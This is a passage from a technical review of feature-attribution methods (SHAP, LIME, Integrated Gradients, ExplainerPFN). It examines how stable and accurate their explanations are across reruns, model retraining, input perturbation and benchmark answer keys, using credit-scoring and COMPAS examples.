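An analyst can avoid choosing a single surrogate by reporting a range. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers every model in a chosen class that fits the COMPAS scores about equally well. Shuffling race and sex among the people in the data increases these models' error by between 0% and 56%, so the models range from ignoring race and sex to relying on them modestly. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but the range still depends on the class of models and the features in the file, and it may be too wide to help. In the opening example, the attribution to income could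 be anything from 0 to 1, even if the regulator knows that the score never falls when income or savings rise.

### ExplainerPFN: guessing attributions from experience

Fonseca and Stoyanovich try to estimate SHAP values from records without fitting a new surrogate to each dataset. They trained a neural network, ExplainerPFN, on many artificial cases with known SHAP values. It is based on TabPFN, a network that takes a whole table as context and predicts missing entries without further training.

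They generated each training task as follows:

1. Draw a random diagram of variables that influence one another, and use it to generate a table.
2. Choose some variables as features and another as a yes-or-no outcome.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the outcome.
4. Compute that network's SHAP values, exactly if there are few features and by permutation sampling otherwise.

ExplainerPFN learned to predict the SHAP values from the table and the small network's predictions alone. To explain an applicant's score, it needs her features, the score itself and a reference table of other people's features and scores. The software runs the model once per feature, each time moving the score and that feature to the first two columns. The model outputs a probability for each of many possible attribution values, and the average of this distribution is its estimate.

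The raw estimates needn't satisfy completeness, so the software makes three corrections. It first shifts all the estimates so that they average zero across the dataset. It then multiplies them by a single factor so that their standard deviation equals that of the predictions divided by the square root of the number of features, which would be right on average if the features' attributions were independent. Finally, it divides whatever is still missing from each person's total equally among her features:

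$$\tilde\phi_{ij}=\phi_{ij}+\frac{\hat y_i-\bar y-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\phi_{ik}}{m}$$

Here φᵢⱼ is the estimate for person i and feature j after the first two steps, ŷᵢ is her prediction, ȳ is the average prediction and m is the number of features. Suppose an applicant with four features has a prediction 0.20 above average, but her estimates add up to 0.12. The final step then adds 0.02 to each feature's estimate, even if the model ignores that feature. On artificial data, the three corrections together improved the estimates, while the third alone made them worse. None of them can fix an error in the relative importance of two features before the final step, because the first two treat all features alike. Fonseca and Stoyanovich report that ExplainerPFN often gets this relative importance wrong.

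They describe the estimate as an average over the models that could have produced the records, weighted by how common each model was in training. They don't claim to recover the SHAP values of the lender's own model. If the four lenders in the opening table were equally common, the ideal estimate for the applicant would be 0.5 for each feature. That is right for two of the lenders and badly wrong for the others, and a better network could not change this.

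Their label for this target, "true to the data", can mislead because the training values apparently came from SHAP's usual independent replacement, so the estimate is an average of SHAP values for models. People who want SHAP with conditioning can estimate it directly from the records. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* does so by giving TabPFN only the features in a coalition and having it predict the model's output. This should also work with recorded scores, although 10 features require predictions for 1,022 coalitions. As before, conditioning would give all four lenders the same attributions, so savings would get credit even for a lender that uses only income.

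### The test on 11 datasets

Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 public datasets with 4 to 10 features. They trained a random forest on each, computed its SHAP values and compared these with ExplainerPFN's estimates. The correlations ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with a median of 0.44, where 1 would mean that the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the SHAP values. With a neural network in place of the random forest, the median was 0.46, so the results don't seem to depend much on the type of model.

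The correlation was highest for a dataset about forged banknotes, with four features. It was only 0.16 for German Credit, the dataset closest to a lender's file. The researchers also checked how often ExplainerPFN found the most important features. For German Credit, the overlap between its top two of seven features and SHAP's top two scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking two features at random would score about 0.21 on average, so ExplainerPFN did worse than chance at the task a refusal letter would require.

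More features generally made the results worse. On artificial data with 50 features, the average correlation was 0.13. Fonseca and Stoyanovich advise trusting the estimates most when there are no more than about eight features and these aren't too closely related. German Credit meets both conditions, so meeting them doesn't guarantee reliable estimates.

Another test used predictions of whether people in Alabama had public health insurance, based on their age, education, income and sex. ExplainerPFN's attributions had a correlation of 0.32 with SHAP's. For education and income, the two methods agreed fairly well about which people had higher or lower attributions. But for one 35-year-old with an income of $30,000, the correlation across the four features was −0.999. SHAP gave sex a strongly positive value and ExplainerPFN gave it a strongly negative one. The researchers picked this person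 to illustrate poor agreement, so the case isn't typical. But without the real SHAP values, nobody could have known that this person's explanation was backward.

### Learning from a few real explanations

An outsider may have some genuine explanations as well as the records, for example if a lender has given SHAP values to a few applicants. These explanations contain information about the model that no number of scores can supply. In the opening example, one explanation that assigns 1 to income and 0 to savings would rule out the other three lenders in the table.

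Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained surrogates on 2 to 10 such examples to predict SHAP values. Unlike the surrogates discussed earlier, which imitate the model, these imitate its explanations. The table gives the median correlation with the random forest's SHAP values across the 11 datasets.

| Method | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerPFN | 0.44 | – | – | – |
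| TabPFN | – | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | – | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | – | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

According to the paper's abstract, such surrogates achieve "high SHAP fidelity" with as few as two examples, but the detailed results don't support this. With two examples, the highest correlation for any surrogate on any dataset was 0.41, and many were close to zero or negative. Four examples were sometimes enough for TabPFN, whose correlation was 0.85 on a small set of heart-scan records. On German Credit, however, its correlation was only 0.16 with four examples and 0.25 with ten.

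ExplainerPFN's median therefore beats that of every surrogate with two or four examples, which is impressive for a method with no access to the model. The result also shows that these surrogates are a weak baseline. Neither approach is accurate enough to explain why a model rejected a particular applicant.

Getting the examples can also take many queries. If each SHAP explanation takes 102,400, as in the credit case described earlier, ten take about a million. An auditor who can send that many queries would do better to explain the applicant's own decision. Learning from examples makes more sense when someone else has already computed them.

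### What the estimates are good for

Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend using their method to decide what to investigate first. Suppose a regulator has files from 50 lenders, and the estimates for one of them suggest that sex plays an unusually large role in its decisions. The regulator could ask that lender for query access and test the model directly. If the estimate was wrong, the regulator will have made only one unnecessary inquiry. The regulator shouldn't clear the other 49 lenders based on their estimates, and the researchers warn that people could misuse approximate attributions as evidence of compliance.

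The estimates can't support a claim about how one model treated one person, such as "the model refused you mainly because of your income", because the claim could be false of another model that fits the same records. Running the estimate again with a different reference table, as Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest, can show that it is unstable. A stable estimate could still be wrong, because every reference table from the same file may have the same gap.

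### Auditing the outcomes

Some questions can be answered without knowing how the model works. A regulator can calculate from the file what share of men and what share of women the lender approved, or how often people with a given score defaulted. The ambiguity about attributions doesn't affect these figures, because all the rules that fit the file give the same outputs for the people in it.

ProPublica's best-known analysis of COMPAS used records alone to compare how often the score wrongly labeled Black and white defendants as high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race, as Humerick (2020) recounts in *Reprogramming Fairness*. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, argues that the report used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Records can't settle which measure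 of fairness matters, which is what much of the wider dispute is about. But both sides could calculate their preferred measure from the same file without guessing the COMPAS formula.

A difference between groups isn't enough to identify its cause. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The disparity could therefore arise without the model using race, but it would affect people just as much.

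Tan and colleagues combined the two approaches by comparing a surrogate for the score with a model of the outcomes. The comparison suggested that COMPAS rated women and Black defendants as riskier than their later records warranted. This finding is less secure than a simple comparison of error rates because the surrogate imitated COMPAS poorly. The researchers also point out that the outcomes may be biased if past discrimination affected who got arrested.

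A lender's file also doesn't show which refused applicants would have repaid, because it records defaults only for people who got loans. An auditor can compare approval rates for all applicants, but can check the lender's predictions directly only for those it approved.

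## Experiments that repeat the explanation

Anyone who can query a model can test an explanation by computing it again with the same software, a slightly altered input or another explanation method. The developer can also retrain the model first. Rerunning the software with new random draws should never change the reasons for a decision, but retraining the model may actually change them.

### Running SHAP again

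Hwang and colleagues tested how much SHAP's explanations vary because of its own randomness. They trained several types of model on four datasets and explained each test case five times, keeping the model fixed but drawing a new set of 100 background rows for each run. This gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each test case.

They measured the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, and the overlap between the lists' top three features, ignoring sign. The overlap is the number of features in both top-three lists divided by the number in either, so lists that share two features score 2/4, or 0.5. The two measures can disagree. The leading reason can also change when the distance is small. If one run gives income 0.050 and savings 0.049, and the next run swaps them, the distance is only 0.0014.

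To judge whether a difference was large, the researchers compared it with differences between randomly generated explanations. For distances, they randomly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, twice, and calculated the typical distance between two such divisions. For rankings, they randomly disturbed one ranking twice. They tried several settings and used the lowest resulting level as the threshold.

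The table shows the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables.

| Dataset | People tested | Features | Run pairs with a different top three | Run pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income (US census survey) | 9,192 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

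The share of distances above the threshold rounded to 0% for all four datasets, so someone who checked only distances would have called these explanations stable. This is partly because the threshold is generous. The formula sets it at about 0.125 for ten features, but on Give Me Some Credit, explanations computed with 100 random rows as background were typically within 0.01 of those computed with all the training rows. The top-three threshold, by contrast, is lower than the smallest possible change, so any change in the top three counts.

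Give Me Some Credit is clearly the worst case, since the five runs didn't all agree on the leading feature for 68% of the people in it. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many of the attributions are small and close together, so a slight change reorders them. This seems plausible, because only 6.7% of the people fell seriously behind on their payments and most predictions are probably near the average. A swap between two nearly equal features is harmless to someone who sees the attributions, but it matters to someone who is told only the top reason.

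It may also be why explanations of confident predictions aren't always stable. Explanations generally varied more for people whose predicted risk was between 40% and 60% than for those below 10% or above 90%, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model showed the reverse.

Alice, the rejected applicant from the first section, is another example. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the attribution to her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs. Her case is unusual, though. For the median applicant in German Credit, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

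The top three features vary less between runs when the background has more rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. With ten features, the software could include every coalition, so the remaining variation must come from the choice of rows. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, of which the software sampled up to 1,024. Even with all the training rows as background, 9% to 13% of run pairs had a different top three for the neural networks. Hwang and colleagues couldn't hold the software's random choice of coalitions constant, so their German Credit results combine variation from the choice of rows and the choice of coalitions.

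Other versions of SHAP also give explanations that vary between runs. On the diabetes data, conditioning on the known features reduced the share of run pairs with different leading features from 7–9% to 5–6%. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, each explanation named ten features, and two runs typically shared only about half of them.

Condensing the background into cluster averages, as described in the first section, makes SHAP more repeatable but changes what it measures. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons when the background was cluster averages, and in 6% when it was random rows.

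### Running LIME again

LIME's random draws cause the same problem. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, explained a random forest's diagnosis of one breast tumor 100 times, with 1,000 perturbed inputs each time. Only three features appeared in the top five every time. In a set of 20 runs, 61% of pairs had the same leading feature.

The results were much worse for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For two patients, pairs of runs agreed on the leading feature only 37% and 31% of the time. This isn't surprising, because LIME had to estimate 600 coefficients from 1,000 perturbed inputs. Its default of 5,000 for tables would probably give more consistent results, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

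Their remedy, S-LIME, has the same name as the method by Gaudel and colleagues described earlier but works differently. It chooses the number of perturbed inputs automatically. The lasso adds features to the explanation one at a time, each time picking the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Before accepting a feature, S-LIME tests whether it beat the runner-up by enough that a rerun would probably pick it again. If it didn't, the software starts over with a larger sample:

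$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_{\text{required}}}{z_{\text{observed}}}\right)^2$$

Here z is the lead relative to the random variation expected between two runs. If z is 0.8 and the test requires 1.64, a sample of 1,000 grows to about 4,200.

With a limit of 100,000 perturbed inputs, S-LIME chose the same top three features in every run for both patients, but the fifth feature still varied for one of them. If two features matter equally, no sample size can produce a stable order, so without a limit the software could run forever.

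Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the tiny weights that most perturbed inputs get when the kernel is narrow. In their tests on photographs, the top 20 patches from two LIME runs overlapped by only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 perturbed images. Their framework, GLIME, builds the weights into the sampling, so it draws images close to the original more often and counts every image equally. Two versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 images.

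That result is probably meaningless for one of these versions, GLIME-Binomial, at the smallest width tested. The formula keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is 0.9999999 when σ is 0.25, so a sample of 400 will almost always be 400 copies of the original photograph. Fitting a surrogate to identical images gives a repeatable answer, but not one that can show which patch matters. The other version, GLIME-Gauss, adds noise to the pixels instead of removing patches, so it doesn't have this problem.

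Slack and colleagues developed a Bayesian version of LIME that reports the instability, without removing it, as a range of plausible values for each coefficient. If the ranges for two features overlapped, a lender would have reason not to name one as more important than the other. But Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation of this method didn't measure how often rankings changed.

The way LIME divides an input into parts also affects its stability. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scans of invoices, budgets and forms, and measured the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 when every run ranks the parts in the same order. The correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, a standard way of dividing photographs, and 0.79 with SLIC, another standard method. Using the blocks of text on the page as parts raised it to 0.93, and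 a plain four-by-four grid raised it to 0.975. Adding a fine grid of 30 by 10 cells to the text blocks lowered it to 0.62. A coarse division leaves fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of queries, which probably explains much of the gain.

### Retraining the model

If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can predict equally well from either, so randomness in training may determine which one it relies on. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

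Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a 30-feature breast tumor dataset and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. Two measurements of tumor size, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Correlation alone doesn't cause this. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order reversed in only 2% of comparisons, because one is clearly more useful to the models.

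Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 were unstable, meaning that their order reversed more than 10% of the time. Some of this instability arose because each model was explained on a different set of test cases. With the same test cases throughout, the number of unstable pairs fell to 102.

They also checked whether SHAP's own randomness could explain the reversals. For a single neural network, changing SHAP's 50 background rows made 11% of the pairs unstable, whereas training 20 different networks made 87% unstable. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that retraining generally mattered more than the background rows on their two small datasets, but the background rows mattered more on their two large ones. A lender with a few hundred records should therefore worry mainly about how the model was trained, while one with tens of thousands should first try using more background rows.

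Switching off the randomness in training hides the problem. XGBoost produces the same model every time if every tree uses all the rows and columns. But when Caraker and colleagues changed which 80% of the records they trained on, 45 pairs were still unstable. A lender that retrains each year on new data would see the same effect.

The researchers simulated the consequences for loan refusals with 10,000 applications and 25 models. Five of the eight features were related kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would have received a different top reason depending on which model explained the refusal. The researchers designed the data to contain this overlap, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is among real lenders. On a real dataset of 32,581 loans, they found no unstable pairs, although three pairs of features had correlations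 between 0.50 and 0.86. One feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that when retraining can reverse the order of two features, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
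- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a prediction, which is what completeness means for SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

To prove this, suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income than on the debt ratio, and another produces a model that does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must also put income first for the second model. But the second model relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. If the ranking puts the debt ratio first instead, it isn't faithful to the first model.

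The argument requires only two models with conflicting feature rankings, and such conflicts usually arise because features are correlated. The result is almost obvious, since one ranking can't match two that contradict each other. It is still useful because it shows that even a better explainer couldn't provide a single ranking that is right for every retrained model.

The paper's more specific claims need further assumptions. The order of two features reverses half the time only if they are interchangeable, so that training is equally likely to favor either one. For boosted trees, where each tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, the paper predicts that the favored feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This assumes that attributions are proportional to how often the trees split on a feature, and that the first tree's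 choice determines the later ones in a particular way. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3. In the researchers' own tests, the ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe their bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which seems to overstate the accuracy of this one.

### How common the problem is

The same researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

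Part of that increase comes from the definition, because a dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair of features, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The unstable pair could be far down the list, so the survey doesn't show that 68% of datasets give unreliable top reasons.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models may be too few to detect instability. They put the chance of detecting it at 60% in one part of the paper and 32% in another. But a small sample can also make a stable pair look unstable. A pair whose order reverses in 5% of models has about an 8% chance of exceeding the 10% limit in a sample of 20, and many datasets have dozens of pairs. It isn't clear which error is larger.

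These rankings also describe average importance across a dataset. For an applicant with an extreme income and ordinary savings, income might be the top reason in every model, even if the two features are equally important on average.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their SHAP values, a method they call DASH. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal averages, and the lender reports them as tied. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability. In tests on artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

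The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. To get the order of two features wrong only 5% of the time, the lender needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where Δ is the true gap between their average attributions and σ is how much the gap typically varies from one training run to the next. For the perimeter and area of the breast tumors, this comes to about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still reversed their order 30% of the time. The reported rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every such average probably used the same ones.

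To reduce the amount of training, they suggest starting with five models and adding more only if some pairs are too close to call. They estimate that this would take about 12 models on average. Training that many is practical for a small credit model but probably not for a large neural network. An outsider with only query access can't do it at all.

More seriously, the averaged explanation doesn't describe the model that made the decision. Suppose half of a lender's training runs produce models that use only income, and the other half produce models that use only savings. The lender deploys one of the income models and uses it to refuse an applicant. The averaged explanation gives income and savings equal credit, although her savings had no effect on the decision. Averaging is a good way to find out which features help predict default in general. To explain why she was refused, the lender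 should explain the deployed model and mention separately that retraining might change the reasons.

### Small changes to the input

Recorded incomes contain rounding errors, and an applicant would reasonably expect a trivial correction to leave her explanation mostly unchanged. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose an index for this called CIES. The software adds random noise to each number in proportion to its size, so noise of 5% would typically move an income of $40,000 by about $2,000. It recomputes the explanation for each altered copy and measures how much the attributions moved:

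$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average weighted change in the attributions}}{\text{weighted size of the original attributions}}\right)$$

The weights are proportional to 1 for the top-ranked feature, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the third and so on. The applicant from the start of the first section had −12 points for income, +4 for employment and −3 for savings. If the noise typically moved income and savings by 3 points each, her score would be 0.73. If it moved employment and savings by 3 points each instead, her score would be 0.83, because a change in the top-ranked feature counts for more.

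Văduva and colleagues tested the index on customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, using four types of tree model. They found that the stability of a model's explanations was affected by its complexity and by adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome to the training data, a common way of improving predictions. An explainer can score low on the index and still be faithful to the model. If a small change in income takes the applicant across a threshold in the model, the model's output changes, and a faithful explanation has to change too.

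Tests with random noise also miss the worst cases. Văduva and colleagues report that other researchers have found tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image that dramatically alter the attributions without changing the prediction. Ruling these out requires a guarantee that covers every small change.

Văduva and colleagues prove one such guarantee. If the attributions never change by more than L times the change in the input, CIES can't fall below a level that depends on L. But L is hard to find. An estimate from sampled changes doesn't cover unsampled ones, and decision trees may have no valid L near a threshold, because their output jumps there.

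Smoothing avoids this difficulty. The software adds bell-curve noise to the input many times and averages the resulting attributions. SmoothGrad, which Tan and colleagues include in their framework, does this with gradients. Two nearby inputs produce almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so their averages must be close. If an attribution always stays within a range of width R, the noise has standard deviation σ and the two inputs are a distance d apart, then the smoothed attributions satisfy

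$$\big|\bar\phi(x)-\bar\phi(x')\big|\;\le\; R\left[\,2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. This works even if the original attributions jump.

In the toy loan model, with income of 1 and savings of 1.01, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings. Swapping the two figures swaps the gradients, so each changes by 1. With noise of 0.1, the smoothed gradients are 0.53 for income and 0.47 for savings, and the same swap changes each by only 0.06, the maximum under the formula.

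The guarantee applies to the exact average, so an estimate from a limited number of noisy copies can still vary a little. Smoothing also makes the explanation describe people very like this applicant instead of the applicant herself. The smoothed gradients correctly show that both features matter for those people, but a tiny change in her own savings has no effect. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the explanation less relevant to her.

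### The same facts in a different format

Storing an applicant's data differently can change her explanation even if her circumstances stay the same. Suppose the toy lender stores the applicant's savings of 3 as two accounts of 1.5 each and adds them up before applying its rule. Her income and score are both still 1. With a background of zeros, SHAP gave income and savings half a point each before the split. It now gives income two thirds of a point and each account one sixth, so her savings get only a third in total. Either account is enough to support her score, so each often adds nothing because the other is already there. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the whole point to income in both formats.

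Grouping values into bands changes SHAP values in another way. When a background row comes from the same age band as the applicant, swapping in the background row's age does not change the prediction, even if the two ages differ by several years. If the lender retrains the model on the banded data, the model may also rely more on other features that carry information about age. Such effects could contribute to the shift of up to 20 ranks that *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* found for age. A lender could also use them to push an awkward feature down the ranking without changing any decision, for example by splitting it into several columns.

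Hwang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating data conversion as part of the model. Many models need a category such as occupation converted into yes-or-no columns. An explainer that works on those columns can create a person with two occupations or none, and it divides the credit for one fact among many columns. Their software instead swaps whole occupations before the model converts them. This makes different models easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what counts as one fact, as with the two savings accounts.

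### Switching to another method

Popular explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues build on work by Krishna and colleagues, who documented these disagreements and found that practitioners often settle them with ad hoc rules. This is understandable, since the software doesn't show which method to believe, but the practice lets a lender choose the explanation it prefers.

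Much of the disagreement between explanations can arise because they measure different things. The table at the end of the LIME section lists eight explanations of the toy applicant's score, all calculated correctly. Income has the larger attribution in four, savings in one, and the two are tied in three. A lender could reduce the disagreement by first giving every method the same reference. If the model is linear and the reference is a single person, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and an unpenalized LIME that switches features to that person's values give the same attributions. With a matched reference, any remaining disagreement must come from interactions between features, curves in the model, LIME's settings or sampling error, and more queries can remove only the sampling error.

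How stable a model's explanations appear also depends on the method. Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Over repeated trainings, 41% of the feature pairs in the breast tumor data were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. They conclude that correlation among the features is the cause, because 97% of the pairs that were unstable with SHAP were also unstable with permutation importance. This overlap is weak evidence, since about 91% would be expected by chance.

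When explanations still conflict, a vote among methods is a poor solution because several of them may miss the same thing. If the applicant has a specific question, it is better to query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### Repeatable but wrong

Telnoff and colleagues checked whether the regions that LIME ranked highest affected the classifier. In their deletion test, they masked the regions from most to least important and recorded the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly if the ranking is right. In the insertion test, they revealed the regions in the same order, which should make confidence rise quickly.

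One method divided the page into its blocks of text, with all the remaining background as a single part. The table compares this with SLIC, the standard method for photographs.

| Measure | SLIC | Text blocks plus one background region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between runs (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Fit of the surrogate, R² (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
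| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The second division gave more repeatable explanations and a better-fitting surrogate, but did much worse on both tests of whether it had found the right regions. The tests aren't perfectly fair, because masking the background can black out most of the page at once. Still, someone who looked only at repeatability and fit would have chosen the division that did worse on these tests.

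More computation might not reveal such an error. In the earlier example of the applicant who missed a bonus point, LIME gives the larger coefficient to the wrong feature even with unlimited samples, so rerunning the software a thousand times would only make a lender more confident in the wrong reason.

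## Tests against known answers and tests with people

Measuring an attribution's accuracy requires a correct attribution to compare it with, and for most models nobody has one. *AGOP-IxG* points out that agreement with other methods or with experts is no substitute. Other methods may share the same error, and an expert such as a loan officer understands lending but doesn't know what a neural network has learned. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, add that researchers don't agree on what "attribution" means.

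Researchers can get around this by building a test case whose right answer they already know, or by ignoring whether attributions are accurate and checking whether people who see them make better decisions.

### Two answer keys for the same credit data

The simplest way to get a known answer is to use a model whose formula anyone can read. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, and Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, both tested explanations this way. Both groups used HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about SHAP and LIME.

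| Method | OpenXAI, logistic regression: share of top features matched (higher is better) | Carmichael and Scheirer, one curve per feature: error (lower is better) | Carmichael and Scheirer, additive neural network: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.193 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Random numbers | 0.149 | – | – |

The error is a cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation divides the credit in the right proportions and 1 if the two lists are unrelated.

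The results probably conflict mainly because the answer keys differ, though the models differ too. OpenXAI appears to treat the model's weights as the correct answer, whereas Carmichael and Scheirer use each feature's contribution to the score. Suppose a lender calculates a score by doubling income and then adding savings, and an applicant is 0.1 above average on income and 1 above average on savings. Income has the larger weight, but savings contribute 1 point to her lead over the average applicant and income only 0.2. SHAP measures contributions, so it ranks savings first, and a tester who uses the weights as the key marks that ranking wrong.

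Integrated Gradients should score lower for the same reason, since in a linear model it also multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. But it got a perfect score, which suggests that OpenXAI's version leaves out that final multiplication. The plain gradient also got a perfect score, while the gradient multiplied by the input got 0.205, close to SHAP's score.

Carmichael and Scheirer's answer key has the opposite bias. In a model that adds up separate effects, exact SHAP values equal the true contributions minus their averages, so SHAP's tiny error mostly confirms that the software works. They multiply LIME's coefficient by the feature's value to get a contribution, which penalizes LIME when the effect is curved. For example, if a feature contributes the square of its value, it contributes 9 when its value is 3. The slope there is 6, so the conversion gives 18.

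Across 2,000 randomly generated formulas, every explainer did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. When features interact, the test checks only their combined credit, so it can't show whether SHAP divides that credit sensibly. A version of SHAP that conditions on the known features did worse than standard SHAP on all three learned models reported for both house prices and handwritten digits. Its errors were 0.111 to 0.209, against 0.001 to 0.049 for standard SHAP. This is expected, because the correct answers come from the model's formula, while conditioning is "true to the data" instead.

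### When the data are known but the model isn't

Most models in use are not simple formulas, so other tests use models trained on artificial data. *AGOP-IxG* generated datasets with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome, and trained neural networks to predict it. The table shows how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, went to the irrelevant features.

| How the outcome depends on the features | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Credit spread evenly |
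|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 16% | 25% | 17% | 75% |
| A few curves and products | 41% | 45% | 62% | 75% |
| Mostly products of two features | 50% | 53% | 63% | 70% |

On the weighted sums, LIME found the top features most accurately, with 92% correct against 80% for SHAP and 69% for Integrated Gradients. It was the worst of the three on the other two tasks, perhaps partly because it used 1,000 perturbed inputs, a fifth of its usual number for tables.

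The networks probably used the irrelevant features, which makes these figures less alarming. The outcomes included random noise, yet the networks fitted the training data perfectly and got only about 85% of new cases right on the two harder tasks. To memorize noise, a network has to tell individual cases apart, and it can use irrelevant features to do that. An explanation that gives those features credit may therefore be faithful. The paper's own method, which filters out unusual gradients, gave the irrelevant features the least credit on all three tasks, but it may have done so partly by hiding what the networks had learned.

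Agarwal and colleagues describe the general problem. Suppose that repayment depends on income, but a model predicts it from the debt ratio, which is correlated with income. An explanation that names the debt ratio describes the model correctly, but a tester who knows only how the data were generated would mark it wrong. They avoid this by using artificial data with independent features and well-separated groups of cases, so that any accurate model has to use the intended features.

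### Planted words

Another solution is to plant a cue so strong that the model must rely on it, and check that it does. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added made-up words to movie reviews and online comments and let those words determine the label. Models trained on the altered data correctly classified at least 99.7% of the test texts with planted words, while models trained on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label.

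The researchers used three kinds of cue: a single word, a word that counts only if a second word is present, and two words whose order matters. The table shows what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top for BERT, a language model from 2018. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Method | Single word | Word plus context | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 perturbed texts | 98–100% | 59–88% | 71–78% |
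| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 69–99% | 50–62% | 47–71% |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% |
| Size of the plain gradient | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% |

The plain gradient's success is surprising because it fails the sensitivity axiom. It did poorly on an older type of network, the LSTM, where it found the single word in only 37% of the online comments, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline found it in all of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that did well in someone else's benchmark will work on a different model.

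The methods' settings also affected the results. Integrated Gradients improved a lot with a different baseline, but barely improved when the number of points on the path rose from 100 to 1,000. LIME needed more than 100 perturbed texts. In the test with a single word to find in online comments, it found the word 67% of the time with 100 texts and 98% of the time with 1,000.

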